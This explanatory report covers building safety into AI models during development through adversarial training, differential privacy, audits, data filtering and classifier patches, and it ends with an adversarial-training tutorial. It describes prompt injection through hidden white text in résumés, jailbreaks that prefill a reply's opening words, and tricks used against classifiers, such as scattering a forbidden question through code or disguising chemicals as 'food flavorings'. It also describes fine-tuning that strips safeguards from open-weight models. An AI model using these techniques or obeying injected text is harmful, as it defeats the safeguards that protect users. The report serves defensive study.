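# Building safety into AI during development: adversarial training, differential privacy and audit tools, and what they leave to law

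## What built-in safety is and what the three tools do

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from data rather than from steps written out by its developers. Developers give it many examples, and a training algorithm adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside it, also called weights) until its outputs fit the examples. This method has known weaknesses. A small change to an input can make the output wrong. The parameters can retain details of the people whose data was used in training. If past decisions in the data treated one group worse than another, the model is likely to do the same.

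*Built-in safety* is protection against these weaknesses that comes from how developers choose a model's data or train it. A *later patch* is protection they add after the main training, such as a filter, a standing instruction to the system or a short corrective training run. Many developers use both so that one failed safeguard does not leave the system unprotected, as the Second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes. Some researchers think the balance is wrong. In *Never compromise with vulnerabilities*, a survey of over 300 works, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) complain that current practice makes governance an afterthought.

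Developers can use three tools to build safety into a model during development. Adversarial training exposes the model to hostile input during training. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much the model reveals about any one person's data. Audit software checks the model against a stated standard. An audit does not itself change the model, but developers can run one while they can still change the data or the training.

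### How developers make a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the work into stages, from collecting data to monitoring the finished product. The table follows that division, with testing as a separate stage.

| Stage | What developers do | Where the tools come in |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing data | Collect, clean and filter examples | Auditors check whom the data leave out; developers decide what a privacy guarantee will cover |
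| Pretraining | Run the long first training on a large body of data, often for weeks or months | Adversarial training and differential privacy |
| Fine-tuning | Run a shorter training that adapts the model to a task | Adversarial training and differential privacy, on the data for that task |
| Testing | Measure accuracy, look for faults, often return to fine-tuning | Audit software and test attacks |
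| Release | Add an interface and filters; publish the parameters or sell access | A last audit; many later patches go in here |
| Monitoring | Track use and complaints, update the model | Repeat audits |

The stages overlap in practice, and different companies may carry them out. A firm that downloads a pretrained model did not control its pretraining, so a privacy method it applies during fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data.

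An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters anyone can download and change. Its developer cannot recall it after release, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can remove its safeguards more easily. The report also distinguishes a model from a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that puts several models behind a chat interface with web access and content processing. A filter usually belongs to the system, so someone who downloads only the parameters does not get it. They do get whatever the training put into the parameters, though further training may change that.

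Most claims about a model's safety have relied on inspecting the finished model. In *SoK*, a survey of machine learning governance, Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues (2021) argued that research should turn to the training algorithm instead, with developers collecting evidence during training.

### An invented example: scoring job applicants

Suppose a company receives more job applications than its recruiters can read. It downloads an open-weight language model and fine-tunes it on 100,000 past applications, each paired with the recruiter's decision. The model then scores each new résumé, and recruiters look only at applicants with high scores.

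Applicants have a reason to cheat, and one way is to put white text on a white background in a PDF file. A recruiter does not see the text, but a program reads it like any other, so an applicant could use it to tell the model to award full marks. Mohan Zhang of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and colleagues searched 196,682 real résumés from the hiring service hireEZ and found hidden text meant to sway selection in 2,030 of them, about 1%. Over nine in ten of those résumés contained no command, only invisible lists of skills, past jobs and similar details, according to the breakdown in ぱふぅ家のホームページ's *AIをだます「就活ハック」の手口* (2026). Such lists could mislead an old-fashioned keyword filter just as well. *1% of resumes contain hidden prompts to trick AI hiring tools* (Nordqvist, 2026) therefore overstates the finding when it describes all the hidden text as instructions. The researchers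 also did not test whether the trick got anyone hired. If the invented company's applicants behaved the same way, about 1,000 of its 100,000 past applications would contain hidden text, and about 70 of those would contain a direct command.

The training data also include personal details such as names, employers, gaps in employment and perhaps an illness that explains a gap. If the recruiters' past decisions favoured one group, the model's scores may unintentionally put the others at a disadvantage.

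### Adversarial training

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. In one well-known demonstration, an image classifier misread road signs after researchers put black and white stickers on them. *Adversarial training* means training a model on attacks made against it so that it learns to withstand them. The developer generates altered inputs during training, pairs each with its correct answer, and repeats this as the model changes. The invented company could insert hidden commands into copies of old applications and train the model to give each copy the score the clean version deserves. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) write in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that stronger attacks in training produce a more resilient model. Adversarial training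 requires a good deal of extra computing and usually reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs.

The developer first has to decide which attacks to prepare for. A *threat model* describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. For images, it normally includes a *perturbation radius*, r, which is the largest change the developer assumes an attacker will make to an input. In one version, each pixel's brightness can change by at most r. A limit like this is harder to set for text, because words can't be adjusted slightly the way brightness can, and the altered text still has to make sense.

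Language models have brought new kinds of attack. In a *jailbreak*, a user writes an input that gets the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. *Prompt injection* places instructions in material the model reads, to divert it from its user's task. The hidden command in a résumé is prompt injection, since the recruiter is the user and the applicant only supplies the document. A hidden list of false skills is neither, but it is still an adversarial example. A company that trained its model only against hidden commands would not have prepared it for these lists, which are more common.

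A threat model can also be wrong because it assumes attackers are more sophisticated than they are. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain. The researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the optimisation methods common in the research literature.

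### Differential privacy

*Membership inference* means working out from a model whether a given record was in its training data. In a simple form of the attack, the attacker checks the model's error on the record. Training reduces the error on the examples used, so if the error is unusually low, the record was probably one of them. This matters for the invented company even if no text ever leaks, because an applicant's current employer might want to know that they applied for a job there.

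*Differential privacy* is a guarantee that adding or removing one unit of data changes the probability of any result by no more than a stated amount. Let M be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one unit. Then for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The numbers ε and δ are the *privacy budget*. Smaller values mean a stronger guarantee. If both were zero, no unit would have any effect on the model and the model would learn nothing, so the developer always has to accept some privacy loss. In practice δ is a very small allowance for cases in which the bound set by ε fails.

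What a differential privacy guarantee covers depends on the *privacy unit*, which may be one text sequence, one document or one person's whole record. If the unit is one application and a woman has applied four times, the ε for all her applications together is four times the stated ε (taking δ as zero).

The standard way to train a model under such a guarantee is *DP-SGD* (differentially private stochastic gradient descent). It limits how far each example can move the parameters, then adds random noise so that no single example's effect stands out. The noise also reduces the model's accuracy. Gary Howarth, a scientist at NIST, points out that small groups tend to stand out more in data and may need more noise to protect them.

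### Algorithmic audits

An *algorithmic audit* is a structured check of an AI system against a stated standard, with a report on the result. The standard can be a technical specification, a law or a voluntary code of ethics. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) sorts audits by these types of standard but describes the boundaries between them as loose. The auditor may work for the developer or come from outside. An audit may cover as little as one model or as much as a whole hiring process, including the people involved.

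An obvious check for the invented company is whether the scores treat groups alike. A common measure is the *impact ratio*, one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group selected most often. If the model passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Most of the work is finding out what to measure, getting the data, and making somebody act on the result. Software exists for all of these tasks. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) summarises a review by Ojewale and colleagues (2024), which covered 435 audit-related tools and arranged the process in seven stages, from discovering harms to pressing for change.

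### What a developer can prove and what a developer can only measure

Differential privacy puts a proven limit on how much a model can reveal about whether any one application was in its training data. Suppose ε = 1 and δ = 0, and an attacker thinks it equally likely that a certain application was or was not in the data. Studying the model can raise the attacker's odds that it was to at most e to 1, a probability of about 73%. With ε = 0.1, the ceiling is about 52.5%. These limits hold for every method of attack, including methods nobody has thought of yet, provided the company's code meets the proof's assumptions.

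A proof can still guarantee very little. Vassilev and colleagues give the 2020 US census release as an example of the large values used in practice. Its ε was 19.61, and e^19.61 is roughly 330 million, a bound so loose that it rules out almost nothing. The real leakage may be far smaller, since the mathematics often allows for the worst case, so they recommend that developers also attack their own models and measure what leaks.

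Adversarial training gives a measured result only. The usual figure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attacks in a test that achieve their aim. If 20 of 1,000 hidden commands raise an applicant's score, the rate is 2%, for those commands. Another applicant may write a better one. The serious test is an *adaptive attack*, which somebody designs with knowledge of the particular defence it faces, and the record here is poor. Vassilev and colleagues recount how one pair of researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and how another team defeated thirteen published defences. Adversarial training is among the few approaches that have held up reasonably well, but this is a fact about the attacks people have tried so far. (There are provable defences too. Randomised smoothing, a different technique, runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an input and takes the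 most common answer, and for some inputs it can prove that no change below a certain size will alter that answer.)

Audit results are also measurements, and they go out of date. An impact ratio of 0.75 describes one version of the model and one set of applicants. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading "within days or weeks" as developers adjust a system and people change how they use it. An audit may also measure too little. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) cites studies of hiring audits in New York City that could satisfy the local law without fully assessing bias.

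### Technical governance

*Technical governance* is the use of technical tools to carry out, check or stand in for rules about AI. The phrase has two senses, and people do not always make clear which they mean.

In the more modest sense, the tools help people make and enforce rules. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) defines the field as technical work that can show where a rule is needed, help officials choose between possible rules, or make a rule enforceable. Better methods for testing a model from outside, for example, would allow more thorough independent audits, and so better enforcement of safety requirements. The paper counts work that makes AI safer only where it supports governance. By that test, the invented company's adversarial training is ordinary engineering as long as it only protects the company's hiring, and it becomes part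 of governance when a regulator asks for the attack success rate. Technical standards often link engineering to governance. In the European Union, a company that meets a *harmonised standard*, a type of European technical standard, is presumed to have met the matching rule.

In the more ambitious sense, built-in safety means that a tool does what a legal rule would otherwise do. A law can forbid the company to disclose who applied, but it depends on staff obeying it and on someone noticing when they do not. Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from the model about a single applicant, whatever the staff intend. People dispute whether such tools could replace legal rules, and Reuel and colleagues themselves warn against relying solely on technical fixes for problems that are partly about values. For example, a privacy budget of ε = 1 has a precise mathematical meaning, but whether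 job applicants should accept it is a question of values.

In an earlier paper, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Miles Brundage and colleagues approached the matter from the developers' side. Companies had been publishing ethical principles that outsiders had no way to check, so they proposed that developers make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that evidence can support or undermine. For example, someone who wants to run sensitive documents through a translation system should be able to check how much privacy it guarantees. They grouped the means of checking into institutions, software and hardware. Institutions included independent audits and exercises in which people try to misuse a system, and software included privacy-preserving machine learning, the family to which differential privacy belongs. They acknowledged that few of these claims can be proved mathematically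 and that, for most, evidence could only make the claim more or less likely. They also thought verification was not enough by itself, because governments and standards bodies would still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

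## Deciding what to build in during training and what to add later

Engineers argued for early protection long before there were AI models to protect. *Secure by design* is the principle that a software maker should plan for attacks while designing a product and not leave customers to defend themselves afterwards. *Privacy by design*, which Ann Cavoukian developed in the 1990s as a privacy regulator in Ontario, Canada, applies similar thinking to personal data: collect little of it, protect it by default, and settle both points before the system runs. (Article 25 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation made a version of this law.)

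For AI models, the argument for acting early has four premises:

- Late fixes cost more than early ones.
- Late fixes leave the unwanted capability or data inside the model.
- People can easily remove late fixes.
- Developers have less reason to act once a product sells.

The evidence is good for some of these and thin for others.

### What a late fix costs

Software engineers often repeat that a fault can cost a hundred times more to fix late in a project than early. The figure goes back to Barry Boehm, whose book *Software Engineering Economics* (1981) drew on large projects of the 1970s at companies such as IBM and Bell Labs. It is intuitively plausible, because changing one sentence in a specification can mean changing hundreds of lines of code and dozens of tests.

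Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, found that nearly every citation for the claim that mistakes are harder to fix later traced back to Boehm's book or his related papers. One table they examined listed nine sources, of which only Boehm's contained real project data and four were made-up examples. They then tested the claim on 171 commercial software projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers had logged their working time to the minute. A requirements mistake took a median of 13 minutes to fix if the team caught it at requirements review and 24 minutes if it lasted until system testing. A coding mistake took 10 minutes at code review and 16 at acceptance testing. Only one such difference was statistically significant, and it was a factor of three.

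This is good evidence against the hundredfold figure as a general law, but weaker evidence about AI. All the projects used one development method, which emphasises catching faults early and is promoted by the employer of two of the authors. The median project lasted 61 days and had a team of six. The data also stop at delivery, so they leave out the faults that matter most here, those fixed after customers had the product.

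The need to retrain is a better reason to expect some late fixes in AI to take much more computing than early ones. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text about dangerous biology from a language model's pretraining data, using less than 1% of the computing that the training itself took. Filtering the data after training would have meant training the model again, so the late fix would have used over a hundred times as much computing. The gap would be wider for a larger model, because the computing needed for filtering depends on the amount of text and not on the size of the model. But this multiple applies only if the fix requires a new pretraining run, and not if a filter outside the model can solve the problem.

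### What stays inside the model

Developers usually use fine-tuning to teach a chat model to refuse harmful requests, after the model has learned from a large part of the internet. Refusal training is therefore a later addition, even though it changes the model's parameters.

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), found that such training can be shallow. A language model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the safety-trained models they studied differed most from their pretrained versions in the first few tokens. A pretrained model with no safety training usually refused when the researchers began its reply with a few words of refusal. A safety-trained model often completed a harmful answer when they supplied the opening words. Fine-tuning on examples where a reply starts harmfully and then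 turns into a refusal partly fixed the problem. So part of the weakness comes from how developers do this training, not from how late they do it.

*Unlearning* is further training intended to make a model lose particular knowledge. A model that then fails questions on the topic may have lost the knowledge, or may only have stopped producing it. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger devised a test to distinguish these cases in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They applied unlearning to a set of facts, retrained the model on some of them, and tested it on the rest. They chose the facts so that knowing some would not help anyone guess the others. The model still recovered most of its original accuracy on the facts left out of retraining, which means the information had remained in its parameters.

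This is a problem for a company that has promised to delete someone's data. It also means differential privacy can't be added later. It has to be applied while the model learns, which for a language model includes pretraining.

The alternative is to keep the model from ever learning the material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with a two-stage filter. The first stage checked every document against a list of keywords that a language model had drawn up from 24,453 biology papers and similar texts. Documents with fewer than two of the keywords, about 92% of the pretraining data, passed. A small classifier could then check the rest and restore the harmless ones. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document the keyword list had caught. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data.

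The researchers tested the models with questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The original test was easy to game, since always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. So they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

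However, a later fix did about as well as filtering. The researchers also tried *circuit breaking*, a short extra round of training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, and it slightly outperformed filtering on ordinary multiple-choice questions. An auditor who tested only the finished models would have had little reason to prefer either method.

### How easily people can remove a fix

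The difference appeared when O'Brien and colleagues changed the models' parameters, as anyone can with an open-weight model. They fine-tuned each model on text about dangerous biology for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, which took around 17 hours on two high-end processors. Earlier protections had typically failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the late fixes did. Circuit breaking failed quickly even when the researchers fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia articles, so a customer adapting a model for an innocent purpose could remove the protection without knowing.

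Ten thousand steps is still not many. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker equipped to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good data may be harder to get than computing power, since the test questions and texts they used cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make. No one knows how much data a real attacker would need.

Filtering also failed in several ways:

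- When the researchers put a passage containing the answer in front of a filtered model, it could use the passage. A model with a search tool could therefore find and use much of what the filter had removed. Circuit breaking did help here.
- Fine-tuning combined with such a passage defeated every defence they tried, including filtering and circuit breaking together.
- Filtering does not seem to prevent bad behaviour that requires no special knowledge. Two other teams removed toxic text from pretraining data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack than models trained on everything, even after both had received safety training.

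O'Brien and colleagues suggest an explanation for the last of these. Precise scientific facts come from a few documents, so a developer can remove those documents. Rudeness or a willingness to help with crime doesn't depend on particular documents, and a model may need to have seen some bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. The results so far fit this explanation, but they offer it as a hypothesis. They also tried adding false biology to the training data to make the models even harder to retrain, but this gave no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores.

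All of this concerns attackers who have the weights. A user who reaches a model only through its developer's website cannot fine-tune away its safety training or switch off a filter on the developer's servers. But the developer can itself leave a filter off. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months while its bioweapon filters were off. Keeping material out of a model's parameters keeps it from every user, including those whose traffic doesn't go through a filter.

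### Whether developers still act after release

The claim about incentives is plausible because a developer can still change its plans before release. After release, customers depend on the product, and a stricter safeguard may block requests that used to work.

Anthropic's actions in the summer of 2026 support both sides. In June the US government, citing national security, told the company to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Willison, 2026). A jailbreak had prompted the order. The models were back by 1 July, and *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a new classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases. The company clearly had a reason to act after release, but the reason came from outside. In August it cut Fable 5's blocks on biology questions by about 85% because too many had been false alarms,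 while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The 85% figure is consistent with commercial pressure weakening a safeguard, but also with a sensible correction that let biologists get on with their work.

A developer racing a competitor to market has reasons to skip safety work before release as well as after it. If weak incentives are the problem, an outside rule may do more good than an earlier deadline for that work.

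### The case for later patches

A developer cannot train a model to withstand an attack that nobody has thought of, and people invent new jailbreaks after a model's release. Pretraining a replacement can take months, whereas Anthropic had its new classifier running within weeks. Developers can also loosen a filter that turns out to be too strict, but it is much harder to restore knowledge they have removed from the training data.

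The most detailed evidence that added filters can work comes from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden subjects. It might permit high-school chemistry and forbid advice on purifying restricted chemicals. A language model wrote example requests and replies of both kinds, and the researchers produced more by translating these, rephrasing them and disguising them as known jailbreaks. They then trained two classifiers on the examples. One checks what the user types, while the other scores the reply token by token as the model writes it and cuts it off if the score gets too high. To cover a new danger, the developer can rewrite the list and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

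The team invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions. After more than 3,000 hours, nobody had succeeded, even though an answer needed only half the detail an unprotected model would give. One attack had seemed to work, but only because a programming error let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. The prototype's main problem was that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which is too much for a commercial product.

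An improved version was much more practical. The classifiers cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions. The system needed 23.7% more computing.

Sharma and colleagues also measured what each layer contributed, using a sample of prompts from the human attackers. The attacks worked about 16% of the time on a model with no safety training and 14% of the time on a model with it. The input classifier reduced this to 2%, and both classifiers together reduced it to 0.5%. Most of the reduction for these attacks therefore came from the classifiers. But both layers were added after the model had learned the chemistry, so the comparison doesn't show how a model that had never learned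 it would have done.

A week-long public trial gave a worse result. Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people took part and that the system held for five days. Then four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants had two advantages over real attackers. An automatic grader told them at once whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal use it could have updated them.

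Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set out to replace this system and began by looking for ways around it. One was to break a forbidden question into harmless-looking pieces, scatter them through computer code, and have the model put them together. Another was to have the model disguise its reply, for instance by calling chemicals "food flavorings". A classifier that saw only the reply could not decode it. But such tricks also make the model worse at the task. On a test of advanced science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another.

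The new system checks each reply together with the request. This makes it harder to evade but takes more computation, so the researchers added a first check called a *probe*, a simple formula applied to the main model's internal activity. The probe monitors every exchange and adds almost no computation, because the model produces that activity anyway. In a month-long test on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the system used a weighted combination of the two scores to decide whether to block them. The table shows the steps from the old system to the new one. A "serious weakness" is an attack that got adequate answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

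| System | Computing, relative to the old classifiers | Serious weaknesses found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, tested again | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading request and reply | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger classifier if needed | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

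Anthropic estimates that the new system adds about 1% to the computing needed to run the model, down from 23.7% for the old one. Refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues retested the old system to 0.05% with the new one. Anthropic reports a drop of 87% because it compares the new rate with the 0.38 points from 2025. The gain in security is harder to judge because the rate is based on a single discovery. If the testers had found three more, the new system would have looked slightly worse than the old one.

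Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in about 1,700 hours of testing. Outside experts found some for the version with two classifiers and no probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has since developed a fully automated attack that succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers. It works even if the attacker can see only whether the system blocked an input. The institute found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it had tested, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025).

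Patches added after training also make it harder for outsiders to test a model. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that companies often update their models without announcing it. When an attack stops working, a researcher may not know whether the model changed, the filter changed, or the attack was never reliable. Auditors should therefore ask for the version and date of the model and of every filter.

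### Three questions to ask about each harm

Since neither approach wins everywhere, it makes sense to decide harm by harm. Three questions settle most cases.

1. Can the developer undo the harm? Nobody can take back a leaked medical history. If the harm is permanent, the protection has to be ready before release, and a measure in the data or the training is worth a good deal of extra cost.
2. Will attackers hold the weights? If they will, the developer should assume that they can discard any filter and fine-tune away any refusal training. Keeping the material out of the training data is the best option available, though a determined attacker may put it back.
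3. How fast does the threat change? If new attacks appear faster than the developer can retrain, it needs a layer it can alter within days, and someone has to watch for the attacks.

The answers can conflict. Help with a biological weapon could do permanent harm, and the jailbreaks that might elicit it change constantly, so a company offering a capable model through its own website has reason both to filter the training data and to add classifiers. O'Brien and colleagues note that a filtered model can still use documents given to it, so a company could still serve legitimate researchers by giving vetted users access to a restricted library. With an open-weight model, this ability is a weakness because anyone can supply the documents.

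Suppose the company with the résumé screener keeps its fine-tuned model on its own servers. Applicants can't change the weights, but they can download the original open-weight model and practise on it, and some of what they learn may carry over to the company's model.

The company should deal with personal data first, because it cannot undo a leak. Before fine-tuning, it should delete details that are not needed for the score, such as names and illnesses, and decide whether to train with differential privacy. If it misses something, the mistake is easier to fix than it would be for the original developer, because fine-tuning on 100,000 applications is a short job. The company can discard the model, correct the data and start again from the downloaded version, which would be safer than trusting an unlearning method.

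Hidden text is better handled by a patch added later, because applicants can change their tricks every week, and a company that keeps the applications can rescore them when it discovers a new one. The simplest defence is to turn each PDF page into an image and extract the text from that, so the model receives roughly what a recruiter would see. This removes the hidden commands and the invisible lists of skills, and it requires no training. Adversarial training is still useful as a second defence against commands in pale grey or tiny print that survive the conversion.

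The company should check the old hiring decisions for bias before it trains the model on them, because an applicant whom the model wrongly rejects may have taken another job, or gone without one, by the time anyone notices the unfair score. It should repeat the check after launch.

If the company later decides to sell the model to other employers as a download, it has to ask the second question again. The PDF conversion is a separate program that buyers may not install. Any personal details still in the weights would go to every buyer.

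## Adversarial training of a classifier, step by step

A *classifier* is a model that sorts each input into one of a fixed set of categories. Researchers understand adversarial training best in image classifiers, because each pixel is a set of numbers, which makes changes to an image easy to measure. Their usual benchmark is CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, of ten kinds of thing, such as cats, ships and trucks. Of these, 10,000 are reserved for testing. *Ordinary accuracy* is the share of unaltered test images the model classifies correctly, and *robust accuracy* is the share it classifies correctly after an attacker has altered every image to try to fool it.

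### The objective and the training loop

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the *loss* small, the loss being a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put a second search inside this one:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where every |δᵢ| ≤ r.

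Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for a training image, y for its correct label, δ for the change to the image and L for the loss. In the inner part (max), an attacker looks for the permitted change that produces the highest loss. In the outer part (min), the developer looks for parameters that keep that highest loss small. If the whole expression were zero, no change within r could fool the model on any of the training images.

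For a large network, nobody can solve the inner problem exactly. The usual approximation is *projected gradient descent* (PGD). The gradient of the loss shows which way to move each pixel value to make the loss rise. PGD moves every value a small step α in that direction and pulls back any value that has gone further than r from where it started:

x(next) = clip[ x(now) + α · sign(gradient of L at x(now)) ].

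The full training loop is then:

1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Shift every pixel value by a random amount within r.
3. Take several PGD steps to raise the loss.
4. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, keeping the original labels.
5. Repeat with the next batch.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues let each value move by up to 8 of its 255 levels (r = 8/255) and took seven steps of 2 levels each.

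It is not obvious that step 4 works, because the worst change depends on the parameters, which have just been updated. By Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, lowering the loss at the worst input also lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem requires a smoother function than a neural network and an exact solution to the inner problem, so it does not strictly apply here. The loss on attacked images still fell steadily in the experiments.

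Mądry and colleagues also checked whether the changes PGD found were close to the worst possible. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images, and the final losses were very similar. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Later work showed that a badly tuned PGD can miss many changes that fool the classifier.

### A linear example

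A model with three inputs is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose its weights are (2, −1, 0.5) and it answers "yes" when the weighted sum is above zero. For the input (0.6, 0.2, 0.4), the score is 1.2 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.2, which is well above zero, so the model answers "yes".

An attacker who can change each feature by up to r reduces the score most by lowering the first and third features, which have positive weights, and raising the second, which has a negative weight. The score falls by 2r + 1r + 0.5r, to 1.2 − 3.5r. At r = 0.3, the input becomes (0.3, 0.5, 0.1) and the score is 0.15, so the classifier still answers yes. At r = 0.4, the input becomes (0.2, 0.6, 0) and the score is −0.2, so it answers no. The answer changes at about r = 0.34.

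The same sum explains why changes too small to notice can fool an image classifier. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and thousands of tiny shifts in the right directions add up. One step finds the worst change in the linear model because the gradient is the same everywhere. A neural network's gradient varies with the input, so PGD must recompute it after each step.

Adversarial training would push this model towards weights that let an attacker change the score less. With weights (2, 0, 0), the score for our input is still 1.2, but the worst score is 1.2 − 2r, so the answer stays the same up to r = 0.6. But the model now ignores two features. For the input (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), the old weights give a score of −0.25 and the new ones give 0.4. If the correct answer is no, the new model gets this unaltered input wrong.

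### Choosing the kind and size of change

A limit on each pixel value separately is called an L∞ limit. The main alternative, L2, limits the straight-line distance between the original and the altered image, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. The same r therefore allows different changes under the two limits. In the linear example, the worst score under an L2 limit is about 1.2 − 2.29r, so the classifier's answer stays the same until r reaches about 0.52.

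A larger r prepares the model for stronger attacks but lowers ordinary accuracy more. The table gives CIFAR-10 results from *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) for two training methods that save compute by taking only one search step. Each cell shows ordinary accuracy, then robust accuracy at the same r against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

| r in training and testing | Plain single step | Modified single step |
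|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 90.81% / 74.72% | 89.02% / 76.14% |
| 4/255 | 87.86% / 61.58% | 85.71% / 62.12% |
| 8/255 | 84.89% / 0.00% | 79.81% / 42.43% |

### Choosing the number of search steps

The zero in the table results from a known failure called *catastrophic overfitting*. With a large r, a single step produces a narrow range of altered images, and the network learns to handle only those. Mądry and colleagues had already seen this in 2017. It is easy to miss because accuracy on unaltered images looks normal, and accuracy against the same single-step attack may too. The modified method in the last column is one of several designed to prevent it.

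More steps are safer but slower, because each one requires another pass through the network. A round of training with a ten-step search, which is common on CIFAR-10, takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary round, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. This is practical for a small network. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, trained one with ten steps in about six hours on a single high-end processor.

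### Choosing the model's size and data

Adversarial training needs a bigger network than ordinary training, because the boundary between categories has to bend around a whole region surrounding each image, not just a point. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, some gave the same answer for every image, even though the same networks had learned successfully with ordinary training.

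Adversarial training also needs more data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers add synthetic ones made by an image generator. For their best model, Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million different synthetic images and mixed in one real image for every seven synthetic ones. Training took over 10^21 arithmetic operations. Another of their models, trained only on synthetic images, still reached 71.7% robust accuracy. Adding more synthetic images stops helping sooner when their quality is poor.

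A developer with a fixed amount of computing can misjudge the balance between model size and training data. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. They used the same amount of computing to train a model with less than a third of the parameters on more images, and gained about one percentage point.

### Deciding when to stop

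Developers can often continue ordinary training for a long time without much harm. In adversarial training, however, robust accuracy on new images commonly peaks partway through and then declines, even as it keeps rising on the training images. This pattern is called *robust overfitting*. One of the strong CIFAR-10 models that Amini and colleagues examined correctly classified 93.4% of its training images under attack, but only 73.9% of test images. The gap in ordinary accuracy was much smaller, 99.2% against 93.3%.

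The usual remedy is to measure robust accuracy after each pass through the training data and keep the best version. The developer should make these measurements on images set aside for the purpose. In their small-network experiments, Amini and colleagues chose the version that did best on the test images, which tends to make the reported accuracy slightly too high. Anyone judging a reported figure should ask which images were used to choose the version.

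### The loss of ordinary accuracy

Amini and colleagues trained the same small network with and without adversarial training, which shows the trade-off directly. They trained the adversarial version at r = 8/255. The attack was an improved form of PGD.

| Largest change to each pixel value | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.36% | 84.59% |
| 1/255 | 49.09% | 81.10% |
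| 2/255 | 4.86% | 77.72% |
| 4/255 | 0.0% | 68.88% |
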